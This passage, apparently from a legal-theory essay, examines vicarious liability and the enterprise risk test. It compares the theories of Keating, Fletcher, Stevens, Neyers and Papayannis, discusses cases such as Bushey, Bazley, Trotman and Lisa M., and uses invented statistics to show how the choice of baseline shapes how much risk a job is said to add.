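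Insurance can change this. If dog owners generally carry liability insurance, the cost of dogfights falls on dog owners as a group, and strict liability begins to work like the water bills in Iowa City. Keating accepts the odd consequence that a careful person's responsibility for an injury depends partly on whether insurance is available.

Keating's argument only weakly supports holding some small employers liable. A roofer whose apprentice drops a tile on a bank's car must pay whether or not he is insured. If he is uninsured and this is the one serious accident of his working life, he is about as badly placed to share the cost as the man with the stick. If it is fair to charge him, the main reason must be that he put the apprentice on a roof above other people's cars.

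### Risks that run one way

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that a victim has a right to compensation for harm from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in order from the risks the victim imposes on the defendant. An aeroplane endangers the people living under its path, who do nothing to endanger it, so its owner should pay for ground damage without proof of fault. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot should be liable for a collision only if he raised the risk above that shared level by flying negligently.

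Fletcher derived this from a right to equal security. Each person may have as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else, and compensation substitutes for safety that someone else has taken away. It does not matter whether the defendant made a profit or his activity was useful. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s, a mill reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Fletcher attributes the owner's liability to reservoirs being unusual in mining country. He would not have imposed strict liability in a textile district full of mills and dams, where neighbours would all have exposed one another to flooding.

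Fletcher's principle fits some employers well. A delivery company's vans endanger pedestrians far more than pedestrians endanger the vans, and a child in a residential home poses no comparable danger to the adult who bathes him. But Fletcher was not writing about employers, and his principle gives a less clear answer in *Bushey*. The crew put the dock at risk, but the yard also put their ship at risk by holding her up, with her hull open, in a fifty-year-old wooden dock. Fletcher also warned that cases between parties who bargain with each other raise special problems.

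Fletcher and Keating disagree about what to do when the risks are equal. Fletcher thought strict liability would just replace the risk of injury with the risk of having to pay for one. Keating answers that this is true only if the payer cannot share the cost. A company that can predict its accidents and include their cost in its prices suffers much less from paying for a broken leg than the injured person would from going uncompensated.

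Fletcher objected to basing liability on loss spreading because it depends on the defendant's wealth and status instead of on what the defendant did. Keating replies that conduct does matter, because under his principle an enterprise is liable only for risks it chose to impose. This answers only part of the objection. Conduct determines which enterprise should pay, but Keating would charge that enterprise instead of the victim partly because it can spread the loss, and that ability depends on who the defendant is.

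### Who benefits from a children's home?

The Children's Foundation made no profit, and the children benefited most directly from its work. If the members of an enterprise should share its losses in proportion to their gains, the other residents should apparently contribute to Patrick Bazley's damages. In practice they might do so, if a large award left the Foundation less to spend on care.

Insurance makes this less harsh. Keating notes that American courts abolished charities' old immunity from suit partly because charities could insure, and he cites a 1953 case against a hospital in Washington State. Premiums pass the cost back to donors and public funders, who wanted the work done and are more suitable people to pay for it. Keating also answers the objection that Bazley himself benefited from the home. The other children received the same care without the abuse, so what Bazley suffered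 was out of all proportion to his benefit.

In *Bazley*, the Foundation argued that liability without fault was unfair to an organisation doing necessary work for the community and might put charities out of business. Justice McLachlin answered that exempting charities would leave the victim without a remedy for the sake of the general good. She reasoned that a charity, like any other enterprise, should bear the loss when it introduced the risk.

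Her answer does not require the Foundation to have gained anything, financially or otherwise. The benefit principle can be kept by saying that an organisation benefits whenever it achieves its purposes, as the Coast Guard does from rested sailors, but then every employer benefits from everything it sets out to do and the principle excludes no one. McLachlin's answer is stronger because it requires only that the employer exposed the victim to a danger.

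### Whose act was it?

Some legal theorists think this line of argument misunderstands tort law. Keating sets out the objection of Ernest Weinrib, a Canadian legal philosopher who holds that a tort claim connects the person who did a harm with the person who suffered it. In his view, the purpose of damages is corrective justice, meaning that the injurer restores what he wrongly took from the victim. A firm's ability to insure, or its likely response to a court judgment, does not arise from anything that happened between the injurer and the victim. If insurance were the reason for making the van company pay, it would be an equally good reason to charge a better-insured company across the street.

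On that view, an employer can owe damages only if the law can regard it as having done the harm. Robert Stevens, an English legal scholar, argues that the law attributes the employee's acts to the employer, not just liability for them. The delivery company is treated as having driven into the pedestrian itself, and it is liable for breaking its own duty to him. This is less strange than it sounds, since a company can act only through people.

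Jason Neyers, a Canadian legal scholar, bases vicarious liability on the employment contract. He argues that an employer implicitly promises to protect its workers from the legal liabilities they incur in doing its work, and that vicarious liability gives the victim the benefit of that promise. The employer pays because of its promise, so the law need not treat the employee's act as the employer's own.

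Both theories have trouble with Curry. If a court attributes the abuse to the Foundation, it must say that the Foundation abused the boy, although it had hired Curry to do the opposite. A supporter of Stevens can reply that the law need not attribute every act, but he then needs a rule for choosing which to attribute. One candidate is to attribute the acts whose risk the job created. Neyers has to suppose that a children's home would promise to protect an employee from the consequences of abusing children, which no sensible employer would do. A well-known English decision, *Lister v. Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), also goes against the implied promise. A lorry driver had injured his father, who worked for the same company, and the company's insurer sued the driver in the company's name to recover what it had paid. A majority of the House of Lords refused to read into the driver's contract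 a promise by the company to indemnify him.

### Accidents that are nobody's fault

The critics share a strong objection. If the employer pays because its business created the risk, it should not matter whether the employee did anything wrong. Suppose that, besides the five injuries a year from its drivers' lapses, the delivery company causes two more without anyone being careless. A driver with no history of illness has a heart attack at the wheel, or a sound tyre bursts and the van mounts the pavement. These injuries are just as characteristic of running a million van trips, and a workers' compensation scheme would cover an employee hurt in either accident. Yet vicarious liability makes the company pay only for the five injuries caused by its drivers' lapses. Stevens and Neyers can explain this easily, because without a wrong there is no breach to attribute to the employer and no liability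 to protect the employee from.

Keating's partial reply is that when two activities together lead to an accident, often only a rule of conduct can show which of them it belongs to. When a van and a pedestrian collide where there is no crossing, for example, both driving and walking have contributed. Keating finds the same idea in Baron Bramwell, the English judge who could not see the reason for vicarious liability. In *Rylands*, Bramwell would have held the reservoir's owners liable without fault, but he thought a road collision could be blamed on one side only if that side had been careless. On this reading, the employee's fault shows that the accident belongs to the employer's activity rather than the victim's.

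That covers the pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus, but not the burst tyre. When a van ends up on the pavement, we can tell that the van, not the person standing there, is the source of the danger without finding that anyone was careless.

A more modest reply is that the theory explains only part of the law. Ordinary tort law decides whether the victim has a claim, and the employee's wrong establishes one. The enterprise's risk then explains why the employer is liable for it along with the employee. This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory less ambitious, because the risk no longer explains why the victim deserves compensation.

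Keating would rather challenge the law. He regards strict liability as a general principle that competes with fault, and thinks judges who believed activities should bear their accident costs would press for stricter rules. He can therefore say the company should pay for the burst tyre too, but critics can answer that he is then proposing a different law instead of explaining the present one.

### The same van, with a contractor driving

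The delivery company's parcels are as dangerous to pedestrians when a self-employed courier carries them as when an employee does, so a theory based on risk seems unable to justify the usual exclusion of contractors. In *Rylands*, engineers and contractors built the reservoir carelessly. The courts did not hold the mill owner liable for the contractors' negligence, but held him liable for the escape of the water he had collected. Someone who wants risk alone to decide such cases might argue from the second ruling that he should have been liable for the negligence too.

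One reply is that a contractor is often an enterprise too. If the courier firm has a hundred vans and good insurance, it pays for its accidents and includes that cost in what it charges the delivery company. People who buy deliveries bear the loss either way, so there is little reason to hold the delivery company liable as well. McLachlin gave a related reason for excluding foster parents in *K.L.B.* She said they were not acting on the government's account, which treats the wrongdoer as having a separate undertaking.

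The reply fails when the contractor is one man with a van and little savings. Keating argues that the law should look at "not corporate form but economic substance", and would treat small firms that work closely together as one enterprise. He cites *Becker v. Interstate Properties* (1977), in which a federal appeal court held a general contractor liable for a subcontractor's tort. The subcontractor was formally independent but underinsured, and the general contractor had negotiated over its insurance and could have insisted on more. The general rule for independent contractors depends on the narrower question of whether the worker is in business on his own account.

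Stevens and Neyers can more easily state the distinction between an employee and a self-employed courier. On their accounts, the courier acts for himself, so his acts are not the company's, and he prices his own risks instead of relying on an employer's promise to protect him. But a self-employed courier who works full time for one company, on its routes and to its timetable, may look very much like an employee. Anyone who says that the law attributes an employed driver's acts to the company, but not this courier's, still has to explain how the two differ. The critics' accounts fit the present rule better than Keating's does, but his gives a better reason to be dissatisfied with that rule.

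### A wrong, or only a bill?

This leaves open whether a careful employer that must pay has wronged the victim. Keating thinks that in most modern forms of strict liability the defendant does wrong only if it causes harm and then refuses to repair it. He calls this a conditional wrong. Papayannis (2025) objects in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice* that this makes injuring people like eating in a restaurant, where the customer does nothing wrong as long as he pays the bill.

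Papayannis proposes a stricter duty, under which the Coast Guard must ensure, not merely try to ensure, that its sailors behave properly on shore leave. It breaches that duty whenever one of them hurts someone. He accepts that nobody can guarantee this, but he thinks tort law is full of duties that people cannot always keep. Even the best driver's attention will eventually wander, and no court would excuse the resulting accident on the ground that perfect attention is impossible. He distinguishes a good reason for taking a risk from a good reason for causing the harm. The Coast Guard may have excellent reasons for granting leave, but it has no good reason for causing the injuries that result.

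Papayannis also asks why the statistical certainty of injuries should reduce a duty not to injure people to a duty to compensate them. If hospitals treat enough patients, some doctors will certainly make mistakes, yet nobody concludes that a doctor may be careless as long as the hospital pays. This matters a good deal for vicarious liability, because most of the harms it covers come from mistakes of this kind. Keating can answer that the doctor or sailor still has a duty of care, and that only the employer's duty is limited to compensation. Papayannis anticipates that answer and thinks it leaves the Coast Guard too detached from what its sailors do.

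Keating distinguishes strict liability from a price. Someone who pays a price buys the right to do as he likes, whereas strict liability holds people responsible even for harm they could not have avoided. His example is *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 case in which a ship stayed tied to a dock through a storm and battered it. The shipowner was right to save the ship, but would have wronged the dock's owner by refusing to pay for the damage. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), a plant that had taken every available precaution still covered its neighbours' land with dust. New York law entitled the neighbours to an order that would have closed the plant, but the court changed the law and awarded them money instead. Keating reads this as a decision to tolerate the harm on condition that the plant repaired it. He thinks it only confuses matters to say that the plant had a duty to do no harm.

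Keating has the better argument about the cement plant, because the court could have enforced an absolute duty and chose not to. Papayannis's duty would explain why vicarious liability requires an employee's wrong, an advantage he does not claim for it. If the employer must ensure that its workers behave properly, it breaks its duty when a driver is careless but not when he has a heart attack. But as Papayannis states it, the duty is wider than the rule in *Bushey*, since Friendly would not have held the government liable for a fire that Lane started in a bar.

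It also seems more accurate for a children's home. If a van company pays promptly for harm caused by a driver's moment of inattention, most people would probably think it had done what it should. Few would say the same of an institution that placed a child in the care of a man who abused him, even if it had checked the man thoroughly and paid the damages in full.

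## How can a characteristic risk be told from a coincidence?

The arguments that vicarious liability prevents harm and that it is fair both cover only the harms that a business produces, so judges must separate these from harms that merely happen around it. They usually state the result in a sentence, for example that damage by returning sailors is characteristic of running a ship, or that a jealous husband's assault in the staff lounge is a coincidence. To reach such a conclusion, a judge must name the kind of harm, choose a baseline (the situation without the employment), estimate how far the job raised the risk above that baseline, and decide how large a rise is enough.

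### A fivefold rate

Some invented figures show the four decisions at work. Suppose that in any year 20 adults in every 100,000 abuse a child or another dependent person, and that among staff with sole custody of dependants the figure is 100. The harm is the abuse of a dependant, and the baseline is life in the community generally. Custody staff commit it at five times the general rate, and the share of their cases that the job adds is

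(100 − 20) / 100 = 80%.

If 50,000 people do this work, about 50 of them will abuse someone in a year, and about 10 of those 50 would have done so anyway. Nobody can tell which 10, so a court that holds employers liable will make them pay for all 50. Employers then pay for 50/40 = 1.25 times the harm the work adds.

The size of this overpayment helps with the last decision. If a job doubles the rate of a wrong, employers pay for twice the harm the job adds, and if it raises the rate by only 5 per cent, they pay for 21 times that harm. A court that wanted a numerical threshold could choose a doubling of the rate, because above that point any given case is more likely than not to be one the job added.

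A ratio can also mislead when the original risk is tiny. A job that multiplies a one-in-a-billion risk by a thousand raises it only to one in a million. The rare victim would almost certainly have escaped the harm without the job, but the employer has hardly any harm to prevent.

### Compared with whom?

In *Bushey*, Friendly compared the sailor with "the community in general", and would not have made the government pay if Lane had caused an accident on the street while walking back from the bar. Read literally, this comparison would excuse the delivery company, whose drivers may be no more dangerous per mile than other motorists. But the job also makes them drive more. If every driver injures somebody about once in 2 million miles, a man who drives 6,000 miles a year in his own car causes 0.003 injuries a year on average. Driving another 30,000 miles on his rounds raises that to 0.018, six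 times as many. The comparison therefore has to count the driving that the employer adds. The van would not be on the road without the company, whereas Lane would probably have walked home from some bar whoever employed him.

In *Bazley*, a child abuse case before the Supreme Court of Canada, McLachlin compared the employee with a stranger rather than the average adult. A stranger with brief access probably poses much less risk, because the general population includes parents and relatives who spend long hours alone with children.

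One can also compare how likely the same worker would be to cause the harm in this job and in another. This accounts for the kind of people who take up the work. Some people who mean to abuse children look for jobs that give them the chance, while employers' checks may keep others out, so the adjustment could raise or lower the estimate of the risk the job adds.

Adding a second group to the example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose youth club organisers, who have less private contact with children than custody staff, commit abuse at a rate of 30 per 100,000. The table gives the share of each group's cases that the job adds under three invented baselines.

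| Compared with | Baseline rate per 100,000 | Custody staff (rate 100) | Club organisers (rate 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger with brief access | 4 | 96% | 87% |
| Adults in general | 20 | 80% | 33% |
| The same workers in office jobs | 25 | 75% | 17% |

The choice of baseline hardly matters for custody staff, but it could decide the case for club organisers, whose job appears to account for nearly nine cases in ten or about one in six, depending on the baseline. Judges who assume different baselines without saying so could apply the same test to the same facts and disagree, as the Canadian judges did when they split four to three over Griffiths and his youth club, though those judges did not argue about baselines.

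If the aim is to reduce harm, the same worker in another job is the better baseline, because it counts only the abuse that would not have happened without the arrangement. A stranger is the better baseline for judging fairness to the child, because it measures the risk the child faced after the enterprise put him in an adult's care, but it makes almost any work with children look dangerous.

The case of the baker at the Canadian residential school also depended on an unstated baseline. The school made the risk much higher than it would have been if the same man had baked bread in a town. But the majority looked only at the risk his duties added, which in effect compared him with the other adults at the school.

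### A tornado at dinner

McLachlin rejected the simpler question of whether the wrong would have happened but for the job, because any employment can be said to cause an employee's wrong in this sense. Suppose a clerk steals a purse in a café he visits only because it is next door to his office. He would not have stolen that purse without the job, but if he steals from cafés wherever he works, the job has not made theft any more likely. The time and place of almost everything a person does during a working day depend on his job, so a particular wrong can pass the "but for" test even if the job did not increase the risk, which is the chance of that kind of event.

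Workers' compensation law has tried both approaches, because compensation statutes commonly require that an injury "arise out of" the employment. The court in *Nowlin v. Industrial Com'n of Arizona* listed four readings of that requirement, which it took from Arthur Larson, an American authority on the subject.

The four doctrines are easiest to compare on the facts of *Deffenbaugh Indus. v. Angus*, decided by the Arkansas Court of Appeals in 1992. Angus had to live on his employer's premises and was on call day and night. A tornado hit his trailer while he was eating dinner with his family. Under the peculiar-risk doctrine he would lose, because tornadoes are not particular to his work. Under the increased-risk doctrine he would have to show that the job exposed him to more danger from tornadoes than other people faced. The actual-risk doctrine requires only that tornadoes were in fact a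 risk of the job, however many other people shared that risk. The positional-risk doctrine requires only that the job put him where the tornado struck. The court applied the positional-risk doctrine, and Angus received compensation.

Colorado has gone furthest in allowing recovery for unexplained injuries. Helen Rodriguez fell down a flight of stairs at work for unknown reasons. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *City of Brighton and CIRSA v. Helen M. Rodriguez* (2014), the majority attributed the fall to a neutral risk, one that comes from neither the job nor the worker, and held that she could recover if she would not have fallen but for the conditions and obligations of her work. The dissenters, whose opinion is reproduced in Cetient's *City of Brighton v. Rodriguez*, objected that a worker could now succeed merely by showing that she was hurt on the job. They also noted that North Dakota's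 highest court had rejected the majority's reasoning in another case about an unexplained fall. Colorado has kept its rule. According to the Colorado Bar Association's *King Soopers, Inc. v. Industrial Claim Appeals Office*, the court later rejected an employer's argument that a worker must show that the injury would have happened to "any person" in his position.

Larson wanted every state to adopt the positional-risk doctrine. Hlinak, in *In Defense Of The Increased-Risk Doctrine In Workers’ Compensation*, reports that states had not followed Larson's advice. He argues that they were right, because the doctrine ignores the words "arising out of" and allocates liability for accidents inefficiently.

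The increased-risk test also has trouble with baselines. According to a separate opinion by a judge of the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals (2023), the test is whether the work exposed the claimant to a greater risk, in quantity or in kind, than the general public faced. Courts have reached different results on ordinary stairs by comparing them with different things. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Roller-Dick v. CentraCare Health Sys* (2018), the state's workers' compensation appeal court compared stairs with level floors and held that stairs at work increased an employee's risk because stairs are inherently hazardous. Another American court compared stairs at work with stairs elsewhere and rejected a claim by a municipal judge who tore a meniscus on sound stairs at work, because nearly everyone uses stairs.

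A loose test is less harmful in workers' compensation than it would be in tort. Employees receive medical and wage benefits in exchange for giving up the right to sue for larger damages, so the employer's liability for an unexplained fall is limited. A stranger has made no such bargain and can sue for full damages. Friendly relied on a treatise that compared the scope of vicarious liability with the test in workers' compensation, but compensation law has at least four tests. His reference to the community in general is closest to the increased-risk test. Under the positional-risk test, he would have had to hold the Coast Guard liable if Lane had shot his wife's lover after meeting the man only because of his berth in the yard.

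### Drydocks and shop windows

Even with a fixed baseline, the answer depends on the name a judge gives the harm. Suppose that each year 1,000 people in every 100,000 damage somebody else's property, and that among seamen the figure is 1,050. Seamen are then 5 per cent worse than everyone else, and fewer than one in twenty of their cases are due to the job. Now count only damage to drydocks. Let the general rate be 0.01 per 100,000 and the rate among seamen 50. That is

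50 / 0.01 = 5,000 times

as common, and practically every case is due to the job. Both pairs of figures describe the same men. These seamen break shop windows and scratch cars as often as anybody else, and the whole difference comes from their being near drydocks.

In a variant of the example, a seaman who spends the night aboard damages the dock instead of a shop window. He does no more damage in total than other people, but damage to drydocks is still 5,000 times as common. Sykes's definition disregards who suffers the wrong, so under it the ship has caused nothing if the losses are of similar size. But the drydock's owner can reasonably reply that the seaman would never have been near his property if the ship had gone elsewhere.

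A narrower description does not always give a better answer. "Assault in the staff lounge" is also thousands of times more common among staff than among the public, who can't get in, so that description would make the employer liable for the jealous husband's attack on his wife's lover. But the husband was a danger to the lover wherever they met, and the lounge was only where the fight took place. Lane, by contrast, was no danger to Bushey's drydock until the Coast Guard brought him to it.

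### A shared bedroom in Spain

The English decision that McLachlin criticised in *Bazley* depended on how the court described the employee's work. In *ST v North Yorkshire County Council*, usually called *Trotman*, the deputy headmaster of a special school took pupils on a trip to Spain, where his duties included sharing a bedroom with a mentally handicapped teenager. He sexually assaulted the teenager. Applying the Salmond test in the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Butler-Sloss described his work as caring for a handicapped teenager on a foreign holiday. She concluded that the assault was not an improper way of doing that work but "a negation of the duty of the council".

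McLachlin objected that the result depended on how generally the court described the act. She thought the English judges should have described it in terms of the teacher's duties to supervise and care for vulnerable pupils on a trip abroad. "Important legal decisions should not turn on such semantics", she wrote, and she quoted the English scholar Patrick Atiyah, who had pointed out that a person's conduct has several correct descriptions, none necessarily more correct than the others. McIvor (2006) compares two descriptions of the teacher's task in *The Use and Abuse of the Doctrine of Vicarious Liability*. If the task was caring for the boy, abusing him cannot be a way of doing it, but if the task was sharing a room with him at night, the assault is easier to see as a wrongful way of doing it.

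The criticism is a little unfair to Butler-Sloss, who did mention the shared bedroom but thought it had only given the teacher an opportunity. McLachlin's description of the teacher's duties, supervising and caring for vulnerable pupils, would not have changed the result under the Salmond test, because abuse is not a way of supervising or caring for a boy. More importantly, *Bazley* changed the question. If a court asks whether putting a pupil alone in a bedroom with a teacher, night after night, increased the risk of abuse, it gets much the same answer however it describes the teacher's duties. In 2001 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that *Trotman* had been wrongly decided, as the Law Gazette reported.

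### What could fix the level?

Under *Bazley*, trial judges should look at the employee's specific duties and ask whether they gave rise to special opportunities for wrongdoing. "Looking after children" is therefore too general a description of a job that included bathing them. This test is less helpful in *Bushey*, where Lane had no duties on the drydock wall beyond getting to his bunk.

The access that came with the job is easier to establish. Keys, passwords, rooms, hours alone and authority over particular people are matters of fact. Two judges who disagree about what a teacher's job was can still agree that he had a child in his room at night. Access also explains why drydocks are the right category for Lane, since few people could reach those valves at midnight. But access is too broad a test. A guard who burns down the building for fun used the access his job gave him, yet McLachlin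 would not have held his employer liable.

The reason for imposing liability is probably the best guide to choosing the category of risk. If the purpose is to encourage employers to prevent harm, the category should be one they could plan for. A school can plan for the risk of abuse on overnight trips by changing who sleeps where. It cannot plan for "crime by teachers", which is too broad to suggest a precaution, or for the exact events of one night in Spain, which nobody could have predicted. If the purpose is fairness, the category should describe the risk to which the enterprise exposed the victim. In *Trotman* both reasons lead to the same category, the abuse of a pupil by an adult who shares his room.

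Describing the harm from the victim's side also prevents the wording from deciding the test in advance. Only a bank's clerk can commit "theft by a bank's clerk", so on that description the job raises the risk from zero, however honest bank clerks are. If the harm is instead described as "loss of a customer's savings through theft", it remains an open question whether the clerk's job made it more likely.

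The reasons can still conflict. When the seaman damages a dock instead of a shop window, total harm is unchanged, so a court concerned only with reducing harm would prefer the wide category, while one concerned with fairness to the dock owner would prefer the narrow one. The narrow category fits Friendly's reasoning better, because he did not think wider liability would prevent accidents and based his decision on what was just.

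### What everyone knows about sailors

Neither of the leading judgments measured a risk. To support his claim that seamen drink ashore, Friendly said only that too many judges had noted it to be worth citing. Reported cases are a poor sample because they include the sailors who got drunk and did damage but leave out those who did none. They show that such incidents are unsurprising, but they can't show that sailors do more damage than welders. This hardly matters for the drydock, because the sailors' access to it is enough to explain the increase in risk.

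McLachlin relied on common sense about jobs with children, and she quoted John Fleming's view that "no statistical measurement is possible" of when such wrongs fall within the scope of employment. Fleming is right that statistics cannot determine how large an increase in risk should count. But research could, at least in principle, show whether custody staff abuse dependants more often than other people do.

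A single employer's records would be of little use, though. Take a home with 40 staff and the rates in the custody example. At 100 per 100,000 it should expect

40 × 0.001 = 0.04 cases a year,

or one in 25 years. At the general rate of 20 it should expect one in 125 years. A home that has run for a decade without a case has learned almost nothing about which rate applies to it. Figures for thousands of homes would be more informative, but many victims never report abuse, and the homes that look hardest for it will appear the most dangerous.

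So judges reason from how a job could lead to a wrong, asking what the worker could do that an outsider couldn't and whether this made the wrong easier. Victims can sometimes supply direct evidence. The victims of Estabrooks, a New Brunswick policeman, testified that they got into his car because he was a policeman, which is better evidence about that case than any average could be. But hindsight affects the judges' reasoning. Once a man has used bath time to abuse a child, bath time looks dangerous, although on the invented figures 99,900 of every 100,000 custody staff harm nobody in a given year.

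When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on who has to prove what. Later editions of Salmond's textbook suggested that the employer should have to show that it was not responsible if a wrong happened on the premises, in working hours and in close connection with the work. McLachlin thought this was more a default than a test, and that it left unclear what the employer would need to prove. Yet Friendly's decision depended on a similar default. Nobody knew why Lane turned the wheels, and the government lost partly because no evidence showed that his reasons were entirely personal.

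Rodriguez's unexplained fall raises the same problem. Colorado's court of appeals had reasoned that uncertainty about the cause should not defeat a claim if every possible cause would qualify. The state's supreme court rejected that reasoning but upheld the result. The reasoning would not have helped Bushey anyway, because the possible explanations for Lane's act included purely private ones, which Friendly accepted would have excused the government.

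### Can the test reach any result?

A judge who is free to choose the description, the baseline and the size of the increase in risk that counts can apparently justify any outcome he likes. McIvor makes a similar complaint about the English courts, which built a new test partly on *Bazley*. She calls that test "much too vague and unpredictable" and says it lacks effective controls. She traces part of the problem to McLachlin's aims of fair compensation and deterrence, which she finds too nebulous to justify liability without fault.

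The older tests were no firmer. Under the motive test, a claim could depend on whether a drunken boatswain had shouted two words. Under the Salmond test, McIvor recounts, the Court of Appeal in the 1960s held a cleaning firm liable for an employee's theft of a customer's mink stole, reasoning that stealing the fur was the manner in which he had done his work of cleaning it. Thirty years later, judges of the same court did not accept that sexually assaulting a boy was a manner of looking after him. Atiyah called some of the reasoning in such cases "verbal sleight of hand". McIvor agrees that the Salmond test had to be abandoned, and she considers the idea of a close connection between the wrong and the job an improvement. She objects mainly to the appeals to justice and fairness that the courts attached to it.

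But a predictable rule can still be a bad one. Butler-Sloss found it hard to imagine any serious sexual misconduct by a teacher that would fall within his employment, and a school's insurer could have set premiums on that basis. A rule that covered everything done on the premises during working hours would be even easier to apply, but it would make employers liable for the jealous husband and not for abuse at a hotel in Spain.

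The risk test has an advantage over the motive and Salmond tests because its steps are open to argument. A lawyer can ask why the judge compared a youth worker with a stranger instead of with the same man in an office, and can look for evidence about either comparison. Under the motive test, no evidence could settle whether a blind-drunk man was trying to serve his ship. The risk test's advantage is mostly theoretical, though, while judges leave their baselines unstated, as Binnie and McLachlin did when they disagreed about Griffiths.

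McLachlin also limited the uncertainty by telling judges to follow clear precedents before they reason about risk. The operator of a Canadian children's home no longer has to guess whether it would be liable for abuse by a carer like Curry. Precedent helps less when workers have a new combination of duties and access, and their employer may learn which baseline applies only after a court has used it.

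## How widely have courts accepted the enterprise risk test?

Few courts outside Canada decide cases by asking whether the employer's business created or materially increased the risk of the wrong. California's courts do, within limits that the state's highest court tightened in the 1990s, and Minnesota's courts use a narrower version of this test. Judges in England, Singapore, South Africa and some American states treat the creation of risk as a reason for vicarious liability but decide cases by another test. Most American courts still use the motive test, and the High Court of Australia has also declined to make risk the deciding test.

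### A ride on a bulldozer

The Supreme Court of California gave up the motive test in 1946, in a case about a building worker who threw a hammer at another man's head. Judge Friendly cited that decision in *Bushey*. The wording California courts now use comes mainly from the California Courts of Appeal's *Rodgers v. Kemper Construction Co* (1975), which relied on *Bushey*.

Kemper was a subcontractor on a dam project. Two of its workers, Herd and O'Brien, finished their shift at 4 p.m. and stayed on the site, drinking beer with the firm's office manager. At about 8 p.m. they stopped a bulldozer and O'Brien asked for a ride. The driver, Rodgers, worked for the general contractor and refused because the rules forbade it, so Herd and O'Brien beat him with fists and rocks. A second fight broke out when Rodgers and a colleague tried to write down O'Brien's licence number. Rodgers could never operate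 heavy equipment again, and a jury awarded him about $220,000 against Kemper and the two men.

The appeal court upheld the award. It asked whether the risk was "typical of or broadly incidental" to the enterprise, a phrase from Harper and James. It also framed the test as one of foreseeability, asking whether the conduct was "so unusual or startling" that it would be unfair to count the loss among the costs of the business. The Supreme Court of California adopted this wording in 1986.

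Kemper objected that the men were off duty. The court relied on workers' compensation law, which in California covers employees who live on the employer's premises even during their free time there. Kemper let its men stay after work, its supervisors drank with them, and it sometimes recruited from the group when a later shift was short of workers. Kemper also argued that the attack came from personal malice. But the men had never met Rodgers, and the jury could infer that O'Brien thought free rides were a perk of working on the project and lost his temper when Rodgers disagreed.

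The result depends heavily on that inference. Two men who had been drinking might have beaten a stranger in a bar for refusing them a lift home, and Friendly would not have held their employer liable. The link to the job is O'Brien's sense of entitlement, which the jury had to infer from his testimony.

### The police officer and the technician

In *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), the Supreme Court of California held the city liable for a police officer who raped a woman he had detained. The court reasoned that police officers have so much power over people that nobody should be surprised when one of them abuses it.

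Four years later, the same court, the Supreme Court of California, decided *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995). A pregnant woman had gone to the hospital after a fall. After scanning her, a technician offered to tell her the baby's sex and sexually assaulted her, pretending that this was part of the procedure. The court held by five votes to two that the hospital was not vicariously liable, though her separate negligence claim against it could continue.

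The majority rejected the hospital's argument that sexual crimes can never be a foreseeable result of employment, and it refused to revive the motive test. It required that the emotions behind the wrong arise from the work, as they do when a quarrel about the work leads to a fight. A therapist's mishandling of a patient's attachment could meet that requirement, but a routine scan produces no strong feelings on either side. The court attributed the assault to "propinquity and lust", a phrase from an earlier federal case. It distinguished *Mary M.* because a technician has no coercive authority over a patient.

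California's test is much narrower than *Bazley*'s, which counts opportunity, intimacy and the victim's vulnerability whether or not the job aroused the wrongdoer's desires. Curry, who abused children in a Canadian home, was already a paedophile when the home hired him, so a Californian court could hold his employer liable only by comparing his parental authority to a police officer's. The majority added that the question was "not one of statistical frequency". Evidence that technicians alone with patients commit five times as many assaults as other people would apparently not have been enough to make the employer liable.

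Justice Mosk, dissenting, thought a jury could find that the assault arose from the work, because the hospital had required a man to touch the intimate areas of women he had never met, with no chaperone present. That seems right if the question is whether the job raised the risk. But the majority reasoned that if duties involving intimate contact were enough, medical employers would be liable for any sexual assault by an employee with such duties, and scope of employment would no longer limit liability.

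The majority also found little guidance in the purposes of vicarious liability. Liability would probably lead hospitals to take more precautions, but the judges could not tell whether these would improve or damage medical care, or whether hospitals could insure against such claims. Two of the five judges in the majority would have gone further and overruled *Mary M.* The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the court seemed to have confined that decision to crimes by police officers against civilians. Later cases support this reading. In *Maria D. v. Westec Residential Security, Inc* (2000), an appeal court held that a security company was not vicariously liable for a rape allegedly committed by a guard on duty. In *Time's Up*, an article in a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, Levinson (2023) calls the effects of *Lisa M.* "chilling".

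### A cookie salesman in Minnesota

Ronnell Lynch sold cookies to grocers for National Biscuit, which had received many complaints that he was too aggressive and took competitors' shelf space. On 1 May 1969 a store manager argued with him about his service and told him to stop swearing in front of children. Lynch dared the manager to fight, beat him when the manager refused, and threw merchandise around the shop.

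Under Minnesota's old rule, the company could escape liability by arguing that the quarrel had turned personal by the time Lynch struck. In *Lange v. National Biscuit Company* (1973), the Supreme Court of Minnesota rejected that rule because it assumes that an enraged man rationally decides to stop working for his employer and start a fight of his own. The court held that an employer is liable when the source of the attack is related to the employee's duties and the assault happens within work-related limits of time and place. It justified this mainly by loss spreading, and secondarily by the incentive it gives employers to prevent such attacks.

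The court's rule is easier to apply than California's because the judge only has to trace the quarrel back to its origin, without estimating a risk. But it covers less, since its limits of time and place would make it hard to hold an employer liable for abuse at a teacher's home, and perhaps for a fight four hours after a shift ends.

*Lange* names seven other states that had dropped the motive test in assault cases, including Illinois, Connecticut and Alabama. The list overstates the support for enterprise risk. Connecticut's courts asked whether the argument and the blow were one continuous transaction, and Alabama's courts asked whether the act was done in or about the assigned work. Neither test depends on whether the business made violence more likely.

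Minnesota itself came closer to the theory in cases of sexual misconduct. According to *Vicarious Liability in Sexual Misconduct Cases in Minnesota*, courts there ask whether the kind of wrong was a well-known hazard of the employment. In *Marston v. Minneapolis Clinic of Psychiatry and Neurology* (1982), which concerned a psychologist's sexual advances to patients, the state's highest court left the issue to a jury because there was expert evidence that such conduct was a known danger of the profession. A plaintiff in Minnesota can therefore strengthen her case with evidence about an occupation, which was of little use to the patient in *Lisa M.*

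### Why most American courts kept the motive test

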